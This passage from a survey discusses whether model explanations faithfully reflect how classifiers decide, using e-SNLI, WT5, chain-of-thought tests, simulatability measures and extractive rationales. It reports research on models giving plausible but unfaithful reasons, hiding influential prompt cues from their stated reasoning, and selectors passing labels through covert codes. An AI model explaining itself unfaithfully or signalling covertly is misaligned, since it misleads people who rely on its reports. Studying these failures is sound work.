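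The case for writing the explanation first depends on the label network using what the explanation states. The phrase "at the same time" may have been enough to produce "contradiction", whatever came before it, and later critics have argued that such models infer the label from the explanation's wording. Camburu and colleagues concluded in their paper that when explain-then-predict gives a correct label, we can be more confident that the label is correct for the right reasons. In her thesis, Camburu drew the narrower conclusion that explaining first can increase the share of correct labels that come with a correct explanation. She added that more research was needed to know whether the explanations reliably show how the model decides.

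### Why the team abandoned BLEU

The team graded only 100 items because grading by hand is slow. They had first tried BLEU, an automatic score from machine translation that measures how many words and short phrases a generated text shares with human reference texts. Predict-and-explain's explanations scored 22.40 against two human explanations of each test pair.

As a check, the third human explanation of each pair was compared with the same two references, and it scored 22.51. The model did as well as a person by this measure, yet only about a third of its explanations were correct. The attention model scored 27.58, well above the human score, but more than a third of its explanations were still incorrect.

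BLEU fails here because people explain the same pair in very different words, while a correct and an incorrect explanation can differ by a single word. They can even use the same words in a different order, as in "A woman is a person" and "A person is a woman". In one test item, the premise described three firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the plain explain-then-predict model generated a 20-word explanation in which they were "putting out of" the station. The graders gave the explanation a zero because of that one wrong word, which would have had little effect on its BLEU score.

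Human grading has problems too. Another test premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The SNLI label is entailment. The attention model predicted neutral, with the explanation that standing in a street facing a camera doesn't mean posing. This scored zero, although it is arguably the more careful reading. The plain version predicted entailment, with the explanation "three young men are people", and earned a third of a mark because this was one of the three points the graders required.

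### How much of the label is in the explanation

Explain-then-predict can work only if the explanation contains enough information to determine the label. In e-SNLI it usually does, since the paper's network trained on human explanations alone labeled 96.83% of the test set correctly.

The 96.83% accuracy from explanations is far higher than the 84.01% that InferSent achieved from the premise and hypothesis. The workers who wrote the explanations already knew the label, which helps explain the gap. A sentence written to justify "contradiction" is likely to signal contradiction clearly, whereas the original pair can be ambiguous. The 96.83% therefore measures how plainly people signal an answer they have been given, not how well a model can find the answer for itself.

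The label network is right 96.83% of the time when given human explanations, but the full attention model, which generates its own explanations, is right only 81.71% of the time. Most of that 15-point loss must therefore come from the generated explanations.

Camburu and colleagues warned that an explanation doesn't generally determine the label. "A woman is a person" can explain why a woman being in the park entails that a person is there, or why it contradicts the claim that the park is empty of people. The contradiction could also be explained by saying that the park can't be empty of people while a woman is in it, which reveals the label by itself. They report that most explanations in e-SNLI are of this more explicit kind, so the explanation-first pipeline suits this dataset unusually well.

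*e-SNLI-VE* (2020) extended the approach by replacing the written premise with an image. Predicting the label from the explanation alone achieved 90.55% balanced accuracy, which counts each label equally. The complete pipeline scored 69.40%, about three points below a similar network that gave no explanations.

### What later models changed

The 2018 networks started from existing numerical representations of single words, but they learned how words combine into sentences only from SNLI and its explanations. Later networks first learn this from huge amounts of general text, which improves both their labels and their explanations. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, repeated the comparison with T5, a pretrained network that handles every task by turning one text into another. In their explain-first model, the second network received the premise and hypothesis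 as well as the explanation, so it could choose a label without using the explanation.

| T5 model | Label accuracy with 10% of explanations (%) | Label accuracy with all explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain first | 83.87 | 89.22 |
| Explain first, label network trained on generated explanations | 90.16 | 90.34 |
| Label first | 90.81 | 90.81 |

With all the explanations available, explaining first lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Jang and Lukasiewicz attributed much of this drop to training the label network on human explanations and then using it on generated ones, which are worse. When they trained it on generated explanations instead, the drop shrank to about half a point. The 2018 pipeline had the same mismatch, which may have contributed to its lower accuracy.

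Explaining first reduces accuracy more when explanations are scarce. A label-first model can learn labels from every labelled pair, but a basic explain-first model can use only the pairs that have explanations. On the two versions of CoS-E, a commonsense question set with fewer than 10,000 training examples in each version, explaining first reduced accuracy by 9 and 11 points. The loss on e-SNLI is small partly because it has more than half a million explanations.

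Jang and Lukasiewicz concluded that models should predict first and explain afterwards. Their results support this if the aim is accurate labels with readable explanations. But they did not test whether a label depended on its explanation, and that dependence was the reason for accepting the lower accuracy of explaining first.

In an example from Jang and Lukasiewicz, the premise is that a bird is flapping its wings on the water, and the hypothesis is that a duck is swimming in the lake. The correct label is neutral, but the label-first model predicted contradiction and explained that "A bird is not a duck." When they supplied the label neutral instead, the same model generated "Not all birds are a duck. Flapping its wings does not imply swimming." They count this as an advantage, because comparing explanations for different labels can help a developer find faults. But it is a drawback for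 a user who wants to know why the model chose contradiction, because the explanation changes to fit whichever label the generator is given.

Chain-of-thought reasoning also puts the explanation before the answer, but Sun describes it as a technique introduced mainly to improve performance, whereas the 2018 pipeline gave up some accuracy to get better explanations. Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy on e-SNLI. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on e-SNLI without further training. The models averaged 59.3% when they answered directly and 59.1% when prompted to reason step by step first. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the same change raised average accuracy from 24.6% to 80.9%. The difference probably arises because mathematics problems require intermediate results, while the relation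 between two short sentences can often be judged in a single step.

Putting six solved examples in the prompt raised the average score on e-SNLI to 72.4%. Adding human explanations to those examples brought it to 72.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a small Mistral model. All are well behind the best models available in 2026, so the results may not hold for stronger ones.

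The content of the explanations still affected the answers. In a related test, Dhaini and colleagues chose the examples by a measure of faithfulness, and the models averaged 76.2% accuracy with human explanations. When the researchers shuffled the explanations among the examples, accuracy fell by 10.6 points, to below the models' accuracy with six randomly chosen examples and no explanations.

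## The case for predicting and explaining in one model

Supporters of self-rationalising models think that explain-then-predict pipelines lose too much accuracy, given that their explanations may still not reflect how the pipeline produced the label. They would train one model to output both the label and the explanation, keep most of its accuracy, and measure how faithful the explanations are instead of relying on the architecture to make them faithful.

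### WT5

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5, a pretrained text-to-text network, to generate both a label and an explanation without changing its architecture or loss function. Given a film review with the prefix "sentiment:", T5 normally learns to generate only a label, such as "negative". Narang and colleagues put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained the network to generate a longer text, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible".

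The method also needs few human explanations. An example with only a label goes into the same training set without the word "explain", so the network learns labels from every example and explanations from those that have one. The team trained the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, on all the e-SNLI labels but only 100 of the explanations, and its accuracy stayed roughly the same. The team also combined e-SNLI with MNLI, a set of inference pairs from many kinds of writing that has no explanations. Human raters accepted 82% of the explanations the model then generated for MNLI pairs.

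Trained on all the explanations, the large model labelled 92.3% of the e-SNLI test set correctly, slightly above the previous best of 91.6%. To grade its explanations, Narang and colleagues showed crowd workers the text, the predicted label and the explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. Most raters accepted the model's explanation in 90 of 100 cases, compared with 78 for the human explanations in e-SNLI.

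These ratings measure plausibility, and the training method gives no reason to expect the explanations to be more than plausible. The network learns to explain by imitating sentences that people wrote to justify the correct label. For the truck pair, the target is the sentence about leaning and touching. Even if the network had reached "entailment" by counting the words in the hypothesis, training would reward that sentence and penalise a true report of the word count. The network also outputs the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the label.

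Narang and colleagues defend asking models for reasons by comparing them with people, who also can't fully observe their own decisions but still explain them to each other. But they admit that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" without describing what caused its prediction, and they call the improvement in interpretability surface-level.

### What a pipeline loses

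Wiegreffe and colleagues took up the question this admission left open. Before testing self-rationalising models, they argued that pipelines are a poor alternative for tasks that need free-text reasons. They trained both designs from the 220-million-parameter version of T5, using two copies for the pipeline and one for the self-rationalising model.

| Label accuracy (%) | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
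|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Self-rationalising | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| Pipeline | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |

The pipeline did worse on all three datasets despite having twice as many parameters. It scored only 1.7 points below the self-rationalising model on e-SNLI, but over 10 points below it on both versions of CoS-E, the commonsense question set. On CoS-E, the self-rationalising model itself scored 4 to 6 points below a model that gave no reasons.

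One problem with the pipeline is that its first network generates explanations without having been trained on labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that an explanation should depend on what it explains. Some datasets annotate the same sentence for several purposes, such as word meaning and grammatical structure, and a generator that received only the sentence would give the same explanation for all of them. To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on human explanations alone and then ran it on generated ones. On CoS-E v1.11, the classifier predicted the right answer from 53.15% of the self-rationalising model's explanations and 45.45% of the pipeline's. On e-SNLI, the figures were 90.52% and 89.11%.

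This result is less favourable to self-rationalising models than it looks. A model that has already chosen a label can write a sentence that makes the label obvious, so a classifier will easily recover the label whether or not the sentence gives the real reason. Hase and colleagues designed their leakage-adjusted measure to correct for this. The comparison does show that the pipeline's explanations carry less of the information its second network needs.

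Even a good human explanation may not contain enough information to identify the right answer. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The pipeline's second network receives this explanation and the three choices, but not the question. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave that network the input as well, accuracy rose by 5.6 and 12.2 points on the two versions of CoS-E, but by only about one point on e-SNLI. The difference is partly explained by e-SNLI's explanations being self-contained.

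The largest of these gains probably overstates how much a good explanation leaves out, because CoS-E v1.11 contains many bad ones. Narang and colleagues found that raters accepted only 16% of its human explanations. One explanation, for a question about what a little girl thought boys had, reads "american horror comedy film directed". A classifier given an explanation like that needs the question because the explanation is useless. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, version 1.0 doesn't have this problem, so 5.6 points is the better estimate for commonsense questions.

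### Two tests of whether label and reason belong together

Nothing in the structure of a self-rationalising model ties the reason to the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that any such model should pass before anyone treats its explanations as evidence.

Robustness equivalence checks whether noise disrupts the label and the explanation at the same point. A network represents each input word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added random noise with a mean of zero and variance σ² to these numbers, raised σ² from 0 to 35, and recorded how many labels changed. They also tracked the quality of the explanations by their simulatability, which they computed as

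accuracy with text and explanation − accuracy with text alone

using trained classifiers as the observers. If labels started to flip while the explanations stayed intact, or the reverse, the two outputs would have to come from largely separate mechanisms.

On CoS-E v1.0, labels and explanations were both fairly stable up to a noise variance of 15, and both collapsed by 20. With no noise, the model answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". At a variance of 10, it gave the same answer but explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it gave no valid answer and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger". The pattern was similar on the other two datasets.

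This is fairly weak evidence of a connection. One network generated the label and the explanation as a single string, and noise strong enough to produce gibberish would probably ruin any two tasks that share an input. The explanations were also not very informative to begin with. A classifier given the text and the model's explanations was less accurate than one given only the text, by 0.86 points on e-SNLI and 6.06 points on CoS-E v1.11.

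Feature importance agreement is more discriminating. It checks whether the words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. The importance of input word i is

a_i = Σ_k ‖ ∂ℓ_k / ∂x_i ‖₁

where x_i is the word's embedding and ℓ_k is the score that the network gives to the k-th word of its output. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the embedding would change that score, and the double bars add up its absolute values over all the positions in the embedding. Summing over the words of the label gives each input word's importance for the label. Summing over the words of the explanation gives its importance for the explanation.

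The researchers then masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of input words that were most important for the label, trained a new model on the masked texts and measured the quality of its explanations. Without retraining, a model could fail simply because it had never seen masked text. They also did the reverse, masking the words most important for the explanation and measuring label accuracy. In both directions and on all three datasets, masking the important words reduced performance more than masking words at random.

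Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the properties they measured as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Suppose that, for the truck pair, the network returns entailment because "touching" rarely appears in contradictions in its training data, and then generates the sentence that leaning over a truck implies touching it. Masking "touching" would harm both outputs, and heavy noise would destroy both, so the model could pass both tests. Its explanation would still be false as an account of the prediction, because the label never depended on any relation between leaning and touching. The tests can show that the label and the explanation depend on the same words, but not that they depend on them in the same way.

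### Reasoning that comes before the label

People now often classify text by prompting a general language model, without training it for the task. The prompt contains the text and the possible labels, and the model may generate several sentences of reasoning before it answers. Some companies use reasoning models this way to moderate content. Reasoning before answering resembles explain-then-predict, but the reasoning is not a bottleneck, because the model still has the original text when it generates the label. To create a bottleneck, a developer would have to delete that text and have a model answer from the reasoning alone.

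Researchers soon found that a model's stated reasoning could leave out what had determined its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a hint at the answer the user preferred. The models could justify the answer the cue favoured without mentioning the cue. Sun cites this work as one of the main reasons to doubt that coherent reasoning is faithful.

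The method has become less useful, partly because newer models fall for such cues less often. Sun also reports a 2026 objection that reasoning may omit an influential cue because the model ran out of room to write, not because the reasoning is unfaithful. In 2025, Martin Tutek and colleagues instead intervened inside models, making them unlearn the information in a reasoning step and checking whether the answer changed. Later work found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text could also shift the scores substantially. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness and found that this did not consistently improve their scores on others. A good score on any single measure is therefore limited evidence of faithfulness.

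Another family of tests changes the text and checks whether the explanation registers the change. A researcher inserts a word into the input and records two things: whether the label changes, and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the correlation between the two, a measure from earlier work:

Phi-CCT = Corr(influence, mention)

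where each quantity is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher inserts 100 words into 100 sentence pairs and 20 of them change the label. The explanations mention 12 of those 20 words, and 8 of the 80 that changed nothing. The correlation is 0.5. An explanation that repeated the whole input every time would gain nothing, because it would mention harmless words as often as decisive ones.

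The paper uses this measure as a reinforcement learning reward, training a model to mention an inserted word exactly when the word changed the decision. This directly addresses the weakness of WT5's training, which rewarded only resemblance to human explanations. One of the paper's worked examples is an e-SNLI pair. However, a model could learn to mention the word without learning to describe its role correctly, which is harder.

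Some researchers doubt that a language model can faithfully explain its own predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no separate information about that process. The paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that do not fit such explanations. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Their explanations were fluent and took little computing to produce, but were only weakly faithful. Post-hoc methods were substantially more reliable but needed considerable computing. As a compromise, the paper uses the model's own explanation to guide the post-hoc search, which reduces the computing needed.

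### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the best evidence for using a model's own explanations. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. For instance, if a model predicts that a patient probably has heart disease, and its diagnosis would change for a younger patient with the same symptoms, a faithful explanation should mention age.

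The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven datasets about matters such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Each dataset contributed 1,000 pairs of a question and a counterfactual, which is a slightly different question. On most of the datasets, the counterfactual was another real record that differed from the first in at most two features. The model under test answered the first question and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, was given that question and answer and predicted the tested model's answer to the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. Five different models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

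Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A_with and A_without are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, accuracy rose from 70.37% to 81.19%. This gain of 10.82 points is 36.5% of the largest possible gain, 29.63 points. An NSG of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value would mean that they lowered accuracy.

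Explanations helped for all 18 models, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Some of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using its explanations.

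Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help as much as the model's own. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The advantage held even for Gemma 3, which produces no hidden reasoning to draw on. This counts against the claim that models have no special information about their own decisions.

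But the borrowed explanations achieved 28.0% to 33.2%, so most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote them. Some of it came from correcting a common error, in which predictors too often predicted that a small change in the question would change the answer. Without explanations, gpt-oss-20b made this error in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With them, the rate fell to 18.2%. The two strongest predictors made the error less often even without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Their NSG was about 23%, compared with around a third for the weaker predictors. The headline figures therefore depend on how strong the predictor is.

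The study also counted explanations it calls highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. These made up 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and about 6% to 9% for the leading commercial ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Meeting the study's definition doesn't prove that an explanation misled all five predictors, since some of them may have been wrong without it too.

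For text classifiers, the main limit is that almost all these inputs were tables turned into text. A typical one lists a patient's age range, type of chest pain and cholesterol level in a sentence. Such a record is already divided into named features, so a useful explanation can simply list the ones that mattered. The truck pair has no named features, and its label depends on an assumption that neither sentence states.

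NSG also varied widely by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes records to 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In a small additional test, Mayne and colleagues replaced the tables with short written scenarios about social stereotypes. Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%, compared with averages of roughly 35% for each on the main datasets. The explanations therefore helped much less on the scenarios, which are the closest thing in the study to text classification, though this may be because of their subject and not because they are ordinary prose.

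The researchers randomly varied whether the reason came before or after the label, so the experiment does not show which order is better. For the Qwen 3 models, they did compare the explanation in the final answer with the raw reasoning generated before it. The explanations in the answer were more useful to predictors. They averaged 135 words, against 722 for the raw reasoning, and were written in response to a direct request for the important factors, which might explain the difference.

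### Explaining by editing the text

A model can also explain its label by showing what would have changed it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tests this on film reviews and on e-SNLI, reduced to two labels, entailment or not. A model labels the text, makes the smallest edit that it predicts will reverse the label, then labels the edited text in a fresh prompt. For the truck pair, it might change "leans over" to "walks past". The edit counts as faithful if the label changes, and the flip rate is the share of edits that are faithful. Anyone with access to the model can check an explanation by running the model once more, which isn't possible with a written reason.

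The study covered ten open models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. On e-SNLI, the average flip rate rose with model size, from 19.8% for the smallest LLaMA model to 88.5% for the largest, and from 51.4% to 93.6% for Qwen. Across all settings, the rank correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

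Mayne and colleagues found a less regular pattern. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but for Gemma 3 it jumped from 17.5% at 1 billion parameters to 36.5% at 4 billion and then levelled off. There was no clear trend among the commercial models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves badly and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. The results of Kalyvas and colleagues are compatible with this, since their flip rates also levelled off among the larger models. With the simplest prompt, Qwen's flip rate on e-SNLI was 80.0% at 7 billion parameters, 94.7% at 32 billion and 93.7% at 72 billion.

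The two studies may also be measuring different abilities. A large model can reverse its own label through skill at inference alone, by writing a premise that plainly doesn't support the hypothesis. "A man walks past a pickup truck", for example, would change the label of almost any competent classifier. Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models to separate what is specific to one model from what any good explainer could provide. Kalyvas and colleagues had no comparable control, such as checking whether one model's edits also reversed another model's labels. Part of the effect of size in their study could therefore come from greater skill at the task rather than from the model representing its own decisions better.

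On e-SNLI, about half of the largest models' edits fell on words that human annotators had highlighted as evidence, up from between a quarter and a third for the smallest models. In one version of the prompt, the model first had to list the words behind its label and then edit only those. Its edits usually became smaller and closer to the human highlights, but they did not consistently reverse the label more often.

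## The case for showing only the passage the classifier read

A language model can write a convincing reason that played no part in choosing its label. Some researchers therefore prefer explain-then-predict models with extractive rationales, in which the explanation is a passage taken from the input and the classifier that assigns the label receives only that passage.

The design guarantees that no word outside the passage reached the final classifier. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe how someone disputing a decision could then point to an important sentence that the model left out, or argue that the selected passage should have led to a different label. They also describe how a developer could tell whether a mistake came from selecting the wrong passage or from misjudging the right one.

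### Learning to select words from labels alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together without any human rationales: a selector, which they call the generator, and a classifier, which they call the encoder. They tested the model on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. If the model predicts five stars for appearance, it should also select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

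The selector gives each word in the review x a probability and uses these probabilities to draw a selection z, a row of ones and zeros that marks which words to keep. In the simpler version it draws each word independently. In the other version each choice also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. The classifier receives only the words marked 1 and predicts a rating between 0 and 1. Training minimises the expected value of

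cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

where enc(z, x) is the predicted rating and y is the true one. The term ‖z‖ counts the selected words, so λ₁ keeps the selection short. The last sum counts the places where a selected stretch begins or ends, so λ₂ encourages the selector to keep its words together.

Typical settings were λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006. At these values, selecting one six-word phrase from the middle of a review adds 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0030 to the training loss. Selecting six separate words adds 6 × 0.0003 + 12 × 0.0006 = 0.0090. A network that received whole reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087, so a scattered selection has to improve the prediction a great deal to offset its penalty.

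This cost is hard to minimise. Neural networks normally learn by making small changes to their parameters and following the direction that reduces the cost. But a word is either in the selection or out of it, and a tiny change in the selector's parameters usually leaves a given selection exactly as it was. Averaging over all possible selections would solve this, but an average review has about 145 words and therefore more than 10⁴³ possible selections. Lei and colleagues instead drew a few selections at random and used the identity

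∂E[cost] / ∂θ = E[ cost(z, x, y) · ∂log p(z | x) / ∂θ ]

where θ stands for the selector's parameters and p(z | x) is the probability of drawing selection z. In effect, training makes cheap selections more likely and expensive ones less likely. The method, called REINFORCE, gives the right direction on average, but any one estimate can be far off. A selection with five useful words and five useless ones gets a single cost, which doesn't show which words were to blame.

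*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) reused the model but drew its selections with the Gumbel trick, a smooth approximation to random choice, to make training faster and more stable.

Lei and colleagues checked the selections against about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked which aspect each sentence was about. The table gives the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. Each method selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other aspects.

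| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector and classifier | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

These results are impressive for a model that learned only from ratings. However, ratings for different aspects of a beer usually rise and fall together, and the team made the task easier by training on reviews where this link was weaker. The measure is also lenient, because it counts anything from a sentence about appearance as correct, including a comma or "the".

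### FRESH

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found the joint training unreliable. The 2016 model needed a long search for good settings, and often selected either the whole text or nothing. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts one after another:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score each word by how much this classifier's attention or gradients depend on it, and keep either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring stretch of consecutive words.
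3. Train a new classifier that only ever receives the selected words.

The scores in the second step don't have to explain the first classifier faithfully, because a new classifier assigns the final label and receives only the selected words. Even LIME's weights could serve as the scores.

Jain and colleagues built each design on BERT, a pretrained network, and compared the designs on five datasets. The table gives each design's F1 score with the better of two selection styles. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

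| Dataset (share of text kept) | Full text | Lei and colleagues' model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of single sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AGNews, news topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference, clinical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies, long film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

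FRESH's scores also varied much less between training runs. Over five runs on SST, they ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the 2016 model. FRESH's scores fell only slightly on long film reviews, where a writer usually gives an opinion several times. They fell much more on SST, whose sentences average 17 words, so 20% is only three or four words.

A passage that is enough for the classifier may still be of little use to a person. Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to label texts from the selected passages alone. On film reviews, the workers were right 92% of the time with FRESH's consecutive passages and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. On MultiRC, where FRESH had almost matched the full-text classifier, they were right 69% of the time with its passages, 65% with random ones, and 87% with passages that people had chosen.

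### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To compare models that highlight words, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put seven datasets with human highlights, including e-SNLI, into a common format. They also defined two scores for faithfulness. Let m(x)_j be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label j when it receives the text x. Let r be the rationale, and x∖r the text with the rationale removed. Then:

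comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

A good rationale scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a lower score means the rationale is more sufficient.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.90 for the pair about the man leaning over a pickup truck, and that the rationale is "leans over" and "touching". Without these words the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only these words it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. If the rationale were "orange vest", removing those words might lower the probability only to 0.89, and keeping only those words might lower it to 0.40. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.01 and sufficiency 0.50, both signs of a bad explanation.

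For methods that give every word a weight, DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over selections of several sizes, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. They applied several such methods to one full-text classifier trained on e-SNLI:

| Word scores from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.472 |
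| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random choice | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Highlights chosen by attention were barely more comprehensive than random ones and did worse on sufficiency, although they agreed with human highlights more often.

DeYoung and colleagues did not compute these scores for models that select a passage first. They considered such models inherently faithful, because we know which words the classifier received, and measured only how well the models' selections matched the passages people selected.

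### Private codes

A reader can know which words a classifier received without knowing how it used them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. If the selector can work out the label from the full text, it can select the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The classifier then learns to check which end the word came from and gets every label right. The selection is as short as possible and sufficient to predict the label, but it doesn't explain why the text is positive or negative. The selector could also signal the label with punctuation, by selecting a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones.

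Joint training does not discourage such a code. Both networks are trained to produce accurate labels from few words, and a code does this with fewer words than a faithful summary.

There is some evidence that real models do this. When Yu and colleagues trained the 2016 model to make very short selections from beer reviews, it tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". They suspect that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. This isn't conclusive, since drinkers may prefer the look of darker beers. But it shows the weakness of the earlier measure, which would count colour words as correct because they come from sentences about appearance.

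A second experiment is more convincing. Yu and colleagues built a selector that first predicts the label from the full review and then selects words with that label as an extra input. From an average of eight words, the classifier got 87.0% of labels right, almost the same as the 87.1% for a classifier that read the whole review. Another classifier, trained on the words left out, was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% when the eight words were chosen at random. The selector therefore removed less of the useful information than random selection did, but its choice of words still conveyed the label to the classifier.

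Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanations" for explanations that carry information in a form the user would not expect. To test for these, they trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, the network was 69.1% accurate for Lei and colleagues' model and 54.2% accurate for FRESH. On AGNews, which has four topics, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%, where guessing would give 25%.

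The results for FRESH are surprising because its two parts are trained separately and so can't develop a code between them. But its selections come from a classifier that has read the full text, and whose pattern of scores may differ by label. Jacovi and Goldberg's test shows that the information in the positions is available to the final classifier, and nothing in the design prevents the classifier from using it, though they stress that the test doesn't prove it does.

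Their other objection applies even when the selected words look sensible. They imagine this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector may have learned from its training data that "Iran" usually means a negative review. If developers also trained it to imitate human highlights, it would not select "Iran", because people don't give that as a reason. It would predict a negative label from "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the classifier, which would then return negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the label, although "Iran" never reached the classifier.

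This greatly weakens the guarantee. Jain and colleagues wanted faithful explanations partly so that people could check whether a model exploits a sensitive feature such as gender. A selected passage that doesn't mention gender shows only that the final classifier didn't receive that information. The selector did receive it and may have made the decision itself.

### Repairs

Yu and colleagues proposed adding a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out. The selector pays a penalty whenever this network does too well:

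penalty = max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

L_p is the classifier's loss on the selected words, L_c is the third network's loss on the rest, and h is a margin set by the designer. The penalty is zero only when the leftover words predict the label worse than the selected ones by at least h. A selector that passes a comma to the classifier and leaves out "pretty gross" would incur a large penalty.

The repair partly worked. For the selector that predicts the label first, accuracy from the leftover beer-review words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy from the selected words fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. Since guessing would give about 50%, the leftover words still held a lot of information about the label. Two people guessed the sentiment correctly from the leftover words 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the 2016 model.

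Yu and colleagues proved that a selection with the properties they want minimises their training objective, but training may not find that selection. The penalty also applies only to what the selector leaves out, so a selector could include every informative word and add a comma as a signal, and the classifier could still rely on the comma.

Arbitrary signals for the class are harder to create when the model must select whole sentences instead of single words. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) points out that one later training objective has the same trivial solution when the model selects single words, because it can pick a full stop for one class and a comma for the other. With whole sentences, the choice between two of them can still signal the class.

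Developers can also train the selector on human highlights. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues found that this raised the F1 overlap between the 2016 model's selections and the human highlights from 0.379 to 0.692, and the model's label score from 0.903 to 0.917. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, needed highlights for only 10% of the training examples. They used those highlights to train an NLI model to judge whether each sentence of a document supports or contradicts a claim, then used its judgments to train the selector.

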